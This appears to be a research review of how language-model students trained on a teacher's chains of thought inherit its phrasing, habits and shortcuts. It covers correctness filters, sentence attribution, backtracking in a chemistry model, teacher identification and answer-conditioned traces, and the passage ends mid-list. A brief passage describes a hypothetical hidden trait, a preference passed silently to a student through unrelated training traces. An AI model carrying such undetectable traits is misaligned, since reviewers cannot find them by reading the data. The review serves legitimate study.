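# How a Teacher Model's Biases and Shortcuts Pass to Students Trained on Its Chains of Thought

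## Training a model on another model's reasoning

In trace distillation, developers teach a language model to solve problems step by step by training it on another model's worked solutions. The model that writes the solutions is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Each solution contains a trace, the chain of thought a model produces before its final answer. Many reasoning models since 2025 have relied on this method at least in part, because it is simple and works well. But along with the teacher's skill, the student also trains on the teacher's usual methods, turns of phrase and recurring mistakes, because the traces contain those too.

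### What goes into the training set

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning model R1, includes a full training example. The problem takes $n$ positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17, defines $S_n$ as the smallest possible value of $\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$, and asks for the one $n$ that makes $S_n$ a whole number. The trace starts by treating each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, so that the sum is the length of a path from $(0,0)$ to $(17, n^2)$. The shortest such path is a straight line, which would give $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$ almost immediately, but the model leaves this argument unfinished. It switches to Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique for minimising under a constraint, and gets the same formula after a good deal of algebra. Then it factors $m^2 - n^4 = 289$, tries the factor pairs, finds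 $n = 12$ and checks that the minimum is 145. The trace also contains several instances of "Hmm" and "Wait", and a remark that the formula seems too simple.

To build a training set from a teacher's reasoning traces, developers need many problems with known answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so asking it the same question twice usually produces two different traces. Developers sample several traces per question and apply a correctness filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer is right. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) sampled 30 traces per question from a version of GPT-3 on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and the filter removed between 34% and 45% of the traces.

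For R1, DeepSeek sampled responses from an intermediate version of the model and kept the correct ones. It checked answers with fixed rules where possible and used a second model to compare the rest with a reference answer. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. The final collection held about 800,000 examples, of which about 395,000 were mathematical and averaged 6,094 tokens each.

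### The loss, and the distribution that minimises it

The student then learns to predict the traces token by token. For a problem $x$ and a target text $y$, made up of a trace followed by its answer, the loss that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give for this kind of training is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

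averaged over the training set. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the target text before token $t$. A token to which the student gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One to which it gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the total down.

The formula does not weight tokens by importance. The step that solves the problem and the "Hmm" before it each count according to how badly the student predicted them. In a text of 6,000 tokens, the final answer may take up two or three, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the reasoning before it.

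It helps to ask what a perfect student would look like. Because the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, the sum above is just $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Suppose the training texts come from some distribution $q$. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

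$H(q)$ is the entropy of the training texts, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the student. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student reproduces $q$ exactly. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for ordinary distillation.

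And what is $q$? Write $p_T(y \mid x)$ for the teacher's distribution, and let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is also how *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the filter. Then

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_T(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\, v(x,y).$$

This filtered-teacher target is the teacher's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The constant $Z(x)$ is the share of the teacher's samples that pass the filter. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) study this distribution for a model that trains on its own filtered samples, and the algebra is the same when the samples come from another model. Most important here, they point out that correct responses keep their relative probabilities after filtering.

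Suppose a teacher attempts a geometry problem 100 times. It uses coordinates in 80 traces, 60 of them correct, and a classical argument in the other 20, all correct. A filter that keeps only correct traces passes 80, so coordinates make up 75% of the student's training traces, compared with 80% of the teacher's original traces. The share falls slightly because the classical argument was more reliable, but the filter has no tendency to even out the methods. If half of the 60 correct coordinate solutions contain a pointless detour, the filter keeps those too. The student is trained to reproduce any regularity the filter doesn't test for, at whatever rate it occurs among the teacher's correct traces.

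In practice, students fall short of the target because they train on a few traces per problem instead of the whole distribution, and a small model may be unable to represent what a large one does. In theory, a student that can't match its teacher should end up less certain than the teacher. The divergence above becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to a trace the teacher writes, so the loss pushes the student to cover everything in the target. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) proves that once training has settled at an optimum, the student's average entropy on the training data equals its loss on that data, and is therefore at least as high as the teacher's.

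This result is some evidence against the view that such training narrows a model, but it is not conclusive because it compares the student only with the teacher. The same paper notes that a student's entropy can fall during training if the teacher's is much lower. Entropy also reflects differences in wording as well as in mathematical method. Finally, the result concerns off-policy training, which uses text from another source. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) contrasts this with on-policy distillation, where the student samples the text itself.

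### How researchers score a student

Three sets of math problems appear often in this literature. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The two exams given each year have 30 problems in total, so a single problem changes a score by more than three percentage points.

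Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is right. DeepSeek estimates it by sampling many solutions per problem, 64 in the case of AIME, and averaging. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. In practice nobody knows $p$. The usual estimate draws $n \ge k$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains a correct one.

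Two models with the same pass@1 score can have different pass@10 scores. If one model always solves the same five problems out of ten and never the others, while another has an even chance on all ten, both score 50% at pass@1. At pass@10, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore treat pass@1 as a measure of precision and pass@256 as a measure of coverage. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64, so there were problems it could solve but usually didn't.

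Pass@k measures variety in reasoning only indirectly, because a model with a single method and unreliable arithmetic will also score higher with more attempts.

### From GPT-3 to shared libraries of traces

Distillation is older than chains of thought. In its classic form, which *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. In 2016, Kim and Rush proposed training the student on whole sequences generated by the teacher, and *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) identifies this method as the ancestor of current practice. It is more practical because the student's developers need only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

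Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, applied the idea to chains of thought, with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as teacher and students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. Magister, Li, Huang, Fu and their respective colleagues published related work within a few months. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Ho and colleagues' largest student scored 5% when they only prompted it to think step by step. Training on one trace per question raised its score to 33%, and training on up to 64 different traces per question raised it to 53%, which suggested that variety in the traces helps. The teacher scored 79%. On GSM8K, which has harder problems, the same student scored less than 7%.

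In January 2025, DeepSeek expanded the scale of this kind of training. It fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1, with no further training. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500 at pass@1, while GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 9.3% and 74.6%. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers over more than 10,000 steps, scored 47.0%. For developers with small models, training on a strong reasoner's outputs appeared much more effective than developing reasoning through reinforcement learning.

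Other groups soon published large collections of R1's traces. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, merged the mathematical parts of four of them:

| Collection | Questions | Traces | Traces taken for the merged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | 191,000 | 418,000 | 418,000 |
| OpenThoughts | 56,000 | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Light-R1 | 75,000 | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Synthetic-1 | 362,000 | 638,000 | 247,000 |
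| Merged, after removing overlaps | 412,000 | 719,000 | 719,000 |

A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the merged set scored 60.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's own student of the same size and base model. R1 was the teacher for all four collections, so merging them added questions and samples but no other model's way of reasoning. A habit of R1's that passed the filters in one collection was likely to pass them in the others.

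### What can come along with the skill

Several different things get called "bias" in this area, and experiments on one of them often say little about the others.

A *teacher bias* is a systematic tendency in the teacher's traces that the task doesn't require, such as an overused method, a recurring error or a stereotype. For example, a teacher might use Lagrange multipliers for every minimisation problem, even when drawing a straight line would solve it.

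A *shortcut* reaches the right answer but skips the reasoning a solver would need if the answer were unknown. On a multiple-choice equation, for example, a model can substitute each option until one fits. The resulting trace passes the filter but doesn't show how to solve the equation without the options. Rationalised traces, which are written to reach an answer the writer was shown, can have the same defect.

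*Style* covers wording, length and layout. For example, R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, while an earlier version more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek designed R1 this way because users liked it, and the choice of pronoun doesn't affect the mathematics.

A *hidden trait* is a property of the teacher that it never mentions in its traces. In a hypothetical example, a teacher tuned to prefer owls to other animals writes only algebra, and a student trained on that algebra also comes to prefer owls. Reading the traces would not reveal the preference.

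### The argument

The worry about trace distillation in mathematics comes down to four premises:

1. Students copy how the teacher reasons, and not only what it concludes.
2. The traces contain flaws that the correctness filter misses.
3. The traces, and the training on them, narrow the range of strategies a student uses, a strategy being the main mathematical idea of a solution.
4. This narrowing limits how much students gain in mathematical reasoning.

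Given the formula for the target, we would expect a student to copy its teacher, but the formula doesn't show what the student does on new problems. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tests this by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the student before training and the student after training assign to each sentence the trained student writes on new problems. Some of these sentences trace back to the teacher, and their presence correlates with the student's performance. This is evidence of copying, but a copied sentence may just as well be a good idea as a bad habit.

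Ho and colleagues checked their accepted traces by hand on one multiple-choice task about dates and found that 27.6% still contained reasoning errors. Lucky guesses are less likely in long traces on problems with numerical answers, so that figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to R1.

The last two premises are the contested ones, and each needs its own evidence. A student might lose most of its strategies and still improve, if the one it keeps is better than anything it had before. Narrowing does damage only if the lost strategies would have solved some problems that the remaining one does not.

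## Which reasoning habits students copy

Researchers mostly find that students use the teacher's habits on new problems instead of going back to their old way of writing, which suggests that they have done more than memorise their training traces. These habits sometimes appear after only a few dozen training examples, and they can persist through a good deal of further training. The evidence is much stronger for habits of phrasing and layout than for judgement, such as deciding which problems need long reasoning.

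### Tracing each sentence to a model

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* tests three publicly available students on problems from AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two of the students are DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that learned from versions of R1. The third, LIMO-v2, has 32 billion parameters and learned from only 800 examples written by more than one teacher.

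The obvious experiment would be to stop at every sentence, let teacher and student each continue, and compare the results. But traces run to hundreds of sentences, which makes this very expensive, and it is hard to say when two continuations count as similar. So the researchers sample only from the trained student, 16 solutions per AIME problem and 8 per GPQA question, and split each solution into sentences. They then score each sentence under the teacher, the original student and the trained student. The score for a sentence of $m$ tokens is the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

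$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p_k\right),$$

so a long sentence doesn't score lower just for being long. Write $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_D$ for the scores from the teacher, the original student and the trained (distilled) student. Each sentence gets the first label that fits:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{shared} & \text{if } |p_S - p_D|,\ |p_T - p_D| \text{ and } |p_T - p_S| \text{ are all} \le \alpha, \\ \text{teacher} & \text{if } p_T - p_S > \beta, \\ \text{student} & \text{if } p_S - p_T > \beta, \\ \text{boosted} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

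The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after asking ten annotators which gaps looked negligible. For each model and test set, they chose a $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 to keep the categories as distinct as possible.

In an invented example, the trained student writes "Let me check this on a small case" with a score of 0.7. If the teacher's score is 0.6 and the original student's is 0.2, this is a teacher sentence. If both of those scores are 0.3, it is a boosted sentence, which either model might have written before but training made more likely.

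On both test sets, teacher and boosted sentences together make up on average more than 70% of what the trained students write. Teacher sentences are most common near the start, partly because the original student doesn't reliably produce the marker that opens the reasoning. Many early sentences also analyse the question and plan the next steps, a habit the researchers suspect comes from the teacher.

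Boosted sentences show a different kind of inheritance, in which training on traces makes the student do more often what it could already do. The researchers sorted sentences into those that carry out a step, those that check earlier work and those that change direction. Boosted sentences checked earlier work and changed direction more often than shared or student sentences did.

This amplification isn't always good. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers, but boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. In LIMO-v2, the largest of the three, boosted sentences in the later part of a trace were instead associated with correct answers. These are correlations, and easy problems might produce both more teacher-like text and more correct answers.

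When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter student on the trace with the most teacher sentences for each question, it averaged 58.7% over four maths benchmarks, compared with 56.2% when they picked traces at random. Counting sentences also favours longer traces, so the gain may not come entirely from their resemblance to the teacher.

A very large model is usually better than a small one at predicting sensible mathematics, so the teacher might score higher on good sentences that the student never got from it, and those sentences would be mislabeled. To check this, the researchers took a student of R1 and used GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher instead. Teacher sentences then became the rarest category. This is the right test, though it covered only one student and one false teacher, and the result suggests that the method detects more than general competence.

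The labels have two other problems. After about 4,000 tokens, nearly every sentence DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student writes is labeled a teacher sentence. The student's original model can only handle texts of about that length, so it presumably predicts later sentences badly, and they get the label almost automatically. Also, because the trained student wrote all the text, its scores tend to be the highest, which makes "boosted" a likely label wherever training changed the model in any way.

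In a simpler comparison that didn't use the labels, the researchers measured how much the teacher's and the trained student's probabilities differed on the teacher's traces. The difference was small on the training problems and only slightly larger on new ones. This is probably the most direct evidence for the first premise, that students copy how the teacher reasons.

Students may also copy which parts of a trace the teacher attends to. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from a DeepSeek student, which served as the teacher, and compared which sentences drew the most attention inside each model. These sentences were more similar across the two models after training than before. Both models were processing the teacher's traces, so the result doesn't show what happens when the student reasons by itself.

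Outside mathematics, students can copy the teacher's habits only partially. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on its coding sessions. The student used every type of action the teacher used, but its successful sessions shared only about 20% of the teacher's patterns of tool use. Its failed sessions shared 19%, so resembling the teacher on this measure had little to do with success.

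### Backtracking in a chemistry student

The clearest case of a single habit passing to a student comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions. The researchers then counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively", from a list they had fixed before testing any prompts on the student.

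| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking events per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after trace distillation | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Student after one round of self-training | 13.6% | 0.32 |
| Student after two rounds | 14.6% | 0.33 |

Before training, the student's responses averaged 3,934 tokens and an estimated 47 backtracking phrases. After training, seven in eight of its responses contained none. Two rounds of training on the student's own outputs raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 42.8%, but barely changed how often it backtracked.

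The count is crude, and Aneesh and colleagues have not yet checked it against human labels. "Wait" might often be a verbal tic rather than a change of mind. But the rate fell by a factor of more than 40, which is too large a drop for an imperfect list of phrases to explain. Even without "wait", the original model produced 6.2 events per 1,000 tokens.

The traces may have contained so little backtracking because Kimi K3 could see the correct product while it wrote, so it had little reason to reconsider. The prompt may also have caused this, since it asked for a concise explanation of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. It shows that the student took on the habits of its training traces, but Kimi K3 may reason differently when it has to find the answer itself. The instructions a developer uses to collect traces may therefore matter as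 much as the choice of teacher.

Losing the habit of backtracking seems to have done little harm, since the original model backtracked constantly and got only 1.2% of the reactions right. A 27-billion-parameter student trained on the same traces improved from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above the 57.4% the teacher scored when it couldn't see the product. A short style probably helped that student, because fewer than half of its earlier responses had reached an answer within the token limit.

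The smaller student seems bad at reconsidering its answers. When the researchers asked it to consider alternatives, it backtracked more than twice as often, 0.66 times per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy didn't change significantly. When they told it its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its incorrect ones. Aneesh and colleagues suspect this is because its training traces rarely include revised answers. Testing this would require training the same student on traces that contain revisions.

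### Copying length without copying when to use it

Spending more effort on harder problems is a more useful habit than writing "wait", and earlier work found that reasoning models have it to some degree. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), their traces tended to be longer on problems that take people longer, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of task.

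Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether distilled students inherit the link between trace length and human response time. They gave six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about everyday causes, to R1, DeepSeek's six students, six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, and DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human response time.

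| Models | Average correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but the length of their traces tracked how hard problems are for humans less closely than it did for R1 or the instruction-tuned models. Hu and colleagues divided each model's average trace length by its accuracy, and this ratio was about 2.44 times as high for the students as for the instruction-tuned models. They conclude that students lengthen their old outputs by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is, and that distillation makes students worse at allocating effort.

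The two main results don't fit together. Suppose an instruction-tuned model writes $C_i$ tokens on problem $i$, and the matching student always writes 2.44 times as many. Then

$$\log(2.44\, C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i.$$

If the students had lengthened every trace by the same factor, their correlation would also have been 0.53, because adding a constant to every log-length leaves a correlation unchanged. It was 0.34, so they lengthen some traces much more than others. The factor of 2.44 describes averages over many problems and can't be applied to any one of them.

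The claim that students got worse has a different problem: the study doesn't compare them with their own earlier versions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the models that DeepSeek started from, and five of the six are not the instruction-tuned versions that Hu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models to separate the effect of reasoning traces from that of learning to follow instructions, which is a sensible aim. But this means that the difference between 0.53 and 0.34 is between two ways of training similar models, and we don't know what the students would have scored before distillation.

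Several smaller issues make the numbers hard to interpret:

- The study takes one trace per problem at temperature 0, which means always choosing the most probable next token. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives 0.6 as the recommended temperature for these students. A single trace is a noisy measure of how much a model usually writes, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.
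- Long questions take people longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, and the researchers adjusted for it. The correlation that Hu and colleagues report has no such adjustment.
- R1 has 671 billion parameters and its students have at most 70 billion. In a follow-up on two GPT-OSS models, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that the larger one matched human difficulty patterns in arithmetic better. Some of the gap between R1 and its students may therefore be a matter of size.

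There is decent evidence that the students copied how much R1 writes better than they copied which problems it writes more about. Their total output was about the same as R1's, but across the problems within a task, their trace lengths had a correlation of only 0.32 with R1's. The instruction-tuned models, which never trained on R1's traces, had a correlation of 0.39, although that difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.09$). Despite matching R1's length, the students were less accurate on the everyday causal judgements, averaging 67.1% compared with R1's 88.9%.

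The students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models even though their token use resembled human response times less, so this resemblance is a poor guide to whether a model uses its tokens well. I would therefore not conclude that students learn nothing about when effort is needed.

### Naming the teacher from the student

If students reliably copy their teachers, it should be possible to identify a student's teacher from its outputs. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?*, using GPT-2 students and five candidate teachers on summarisation, question answering and instruction following. Comparing the words in student and teacher outputs barely beat chance, and choosing the teacher that assigned the student's text the highest probability didn't work reliably either. Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its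 part of speech, so that "the short proof fails" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and trained a simple classifier on the most common four-word patterns. It picked the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing.

Rawat and colleagues get much better results by using an earlier version of the student as a reference. They take a text $y$ from a candidate teacher and compute

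$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y),$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the average loss per token under the student and under the reference model. The score is high if training made this teacher's text easier for the student to predict. Subtracting matters because some models write text that is easy for everyone to predict, and without a reference they look like the teacher of every student.

The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had trained, choosing among four candidates, and for all seven public students of R1, choosing among ten. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of three teachers, so the signature appears long before a student has learned much mathematics. When the researchers hid R1's traces and used only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero, which means the signature is in the reasoning.

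A teacher's signature in a student's writing can also largely survive later training, including reinforcement learning that improves the student's answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied 12 public models that various groups built by further training two of R1's students. For ten of them, this later training used rewards or self-play and no new text from R1. The researchers' method, which uses only grammatical patterns in a model's current outputs, picked R1 as the teacher for all 12, on both conversation and mathematical prompts. It did not pick R1 for the two original models from before distillation. In 13 other public training histories, the teacher's signature appeared at distillation and remained at every later checkpoint.

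Jang and colleagues found, however, that further supervised training on other text can make the earlier teacher impossible to identify. This is consistent with the chemistry result, in which one round of supervised training almost completely replaced the original model's style. Their method also has trouble distinguishing a teacher from closely related models.

All of these methods need to pool many outputs. *Poster* (2026) found that single examples hardly distinguish distilled models from independent ones, but combining the same signal over a whole set of examples separates them perfectly. The signal got weaker when the student had trained on the teacher's own paraphrases of its traces, and weaker again when a different model wrote the paraphrases. These methods therefore detect wording, at least in part. A student that learned the teacher's usual method from paraphrased traces could be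 harder to detect, and an easily recognisable style doesn't rule out that a student might solve problems in its own way.

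## Shortcuts that survive a check of the final answer

A correctness filter can't distinguish a trace that derives the answer from one that starts with the answer and works backwards to justify it. Many developers collect these rationalised traces on purpose, by showing the teacher the answers to problems it failed to solve. Training on them can badly harm a student that is already strong.

### Why developers show the teacher the answer

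*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning. The model attempted every problem in a training set, and the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the traces that reached correct answers. The improved model then wrote the next batch of traces, and the cycle repeated. Failed problems contributed nothing to training, so progress stopped once the model ran out of new problems it could solve.

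They called their fix rationalisation. For each failed problem, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They removed this hint before training, so the example looked as if the model had found the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but rationalised traces covered just 0.5% of the training problems, so this was a weak test of the method.

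Even in this early work, some traces with right answers contained poor arguments. A common one was to say that the answer must have a certain property, assert without giving a reason that one option had it, and conclude that this option was correct.

Developers could instead let the model try more often, but Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures made things worse, because more traces reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Stronger teachers can also fail repeatedly. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of hard problems when tested on AIME 2025. Developers are reluctant to discard these problems because a student might learn the most from them.

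### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this practice harms the student in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. For each problem, the model wrote two traces under an answer-blind prompt, which asked only for a solution, and two under an answer-shown prompt, which included the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept the first correct trace from each pair and used only the 935 problems that had a correct trace under both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces, with identical settings, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

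The answer-blind student scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost exactly what Qwen3-8B had scored before training (95.2%). The answer-shown student scored 78.9%. Lee and colleagues call the difference of 16.2 points the leakage penalty, and it was larger on most of the harder problems:

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-shown student | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
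| MATH-500, level 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 98.1% | 84.1% | 14.1 |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 98.4% | 83.5% | 14.9 |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 95.6% | 74.2% | 21.4 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 89.8% | 70.9% | 18.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

(Rounding accounts for the discrepancies of 0.1.) The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since the penalty was slightly smaller at level 5 than at level 4. But the gap on AIME is large, equivalent to about 16 of the 60 problems, and it was between 26.7 and 28.3 points for every seed.

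One possible explanation is that the answer-shown traces were too short, by about 5,800 characters on average compared with the answer-blind ones, and so trained the student to think too little. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained another student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0%, so length was not the problem.

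The answer-shown prompt reveals the answer and tells the model to write towards it. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution first and reveal the answer only at the end, the penalty fell to 4.3 points. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to argue for a known conclusion, and seeing the answer did little harm by itself.

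### Announcing an answer before deriving it

Rationalised traces often state the answer near the beginning. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate, the share of traces in which the correct answer first appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. For a set $C$ of traces,

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2],$$

where $\text{pos}(c)$ is the relative position of the first mention, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces, 36.0% for those with the derive-first instruction and 47.4% for the answer-shown traces. Some early mentions are presumably accidental, since a number like 2 can turn up in the first lines of any solution.

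To find out whether the early-answer traces caused the damage, the researchers divided the answer-shown set by this criterion and trained a student on each part. Problems with early answers might simply be different, so they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems. The scores on MATH-500 for one seed were:

| Problems | Trained on answer-shown traces | Trained on answer-blind traces |
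|---|---|---|
| 438 where the answer-shown trace states the answer early | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| 497 where it does not | 86.2% | 94.8% |

The student trained on early-answer traces lost 29.8 points, compared with 8.6 points for the student trained on the other traces. Averaged over three seeds, the difference between the two losses was 16.9 points. Early-answer traces therefore cause most of the loss, but filtering them out would not eliminate it.

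The researchers then edited the 438 early-answer traces, deleting only the line in each where the answer first appears. This line typically made up 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points.

This result doesn't fit well with the paper's description of these traces as justifications written backwards from the answer. Deleting one line shouldn't have repaired the trace if the rest were worthless as a derivation. Most of the remaining text seems to be usable mathematics, and the main problem is apparently the announcement.

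The training loss may explain why announcing the answer is so harmful. Suppose a trace begins with "The answer should be 145, so let's see why." The teacher copied 145 from its prompt, but the student's prompt doesn't contain it. The student can reduce its loss on that number only by getting better at guessing it from the problem without any working. On a new problem, it may then guess an answer at the start and spend the rest of the trace justifying it.

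The answer-shown student's own solutions are consistent with this. When it solved MATH-500 problems without seeing the answers, 48.7% of its traces stated their eventual answer in the first fifth, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Among its traces with a wrong final answer, 74.2% did so. Harder problems may explain part of that, but a gap of 9.4 points remained among the 387 problems that both students and the original model solved. The answer-shown student's traces were also 29% longer, which weakens this evidence because a fifth of a longer trace covers more text. With a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

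The student also gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. It had trained on shorter traces but wrote longer ones, perhaps because it had never learned to work towards an answer it didn't have. Even on the problems both students finished, it scored 9.5 points lower.

### Why a hint is not the same as a filter

Lee and colleagues describe the two prompts as sampling from two distributions, $P(c \mid x)$ and $P(c \mid x, a)$, where $c$ is the trace, $x$ the problem and $a$ the correct answer. They argue that training on the latter teaches a policy that the student can't follow once the answer is gone. This is right, but the notation hides something. By Bayes' rule,

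$$P(c \mid x, a) = \frac{P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)}{P(a \mid x)}.$$

If every trace ends in one definite answer, $P(a \mid x, c)$ is 1 for traces that reach $a$ and 0 for all others. The right-hand side is then the filtered-teacher target from the start of this report, with $P(a \mid x)$ as the constant $Z(x)$. So exact conditioning on the answer would produce the same distribution of traces as sampling without the answer and keeping only the traces that reach it.

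A model with the answer in its prompt writes the kind of text that tends to follow such a prompt instead of doing this calculation. That text includes early announcements that would be much less common in its unaided traces. This also explains why the instruction matters so much, since a neutral one brings the text closer to what the model would have written without the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues recognised in 2022 that rationalised traces come from a different distribution. They suggested that this distribution might be a better place to search for good reasoning, but left it to future work to determine when rationalisation helps.

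### How far the penalty extends

The main experiment trains a strong model on its own traces, so the student had almost nothing to gain. It shows how much harm rationalised traces can do to existing skills, but it says less about how much a weaker student could learn from them. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated it with several other pairs of teacher and student:

- Traces from two unrelated teachers, Nemotron-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, gave a Qwen3-8B student penalties of 14.8 and 10.2 points.
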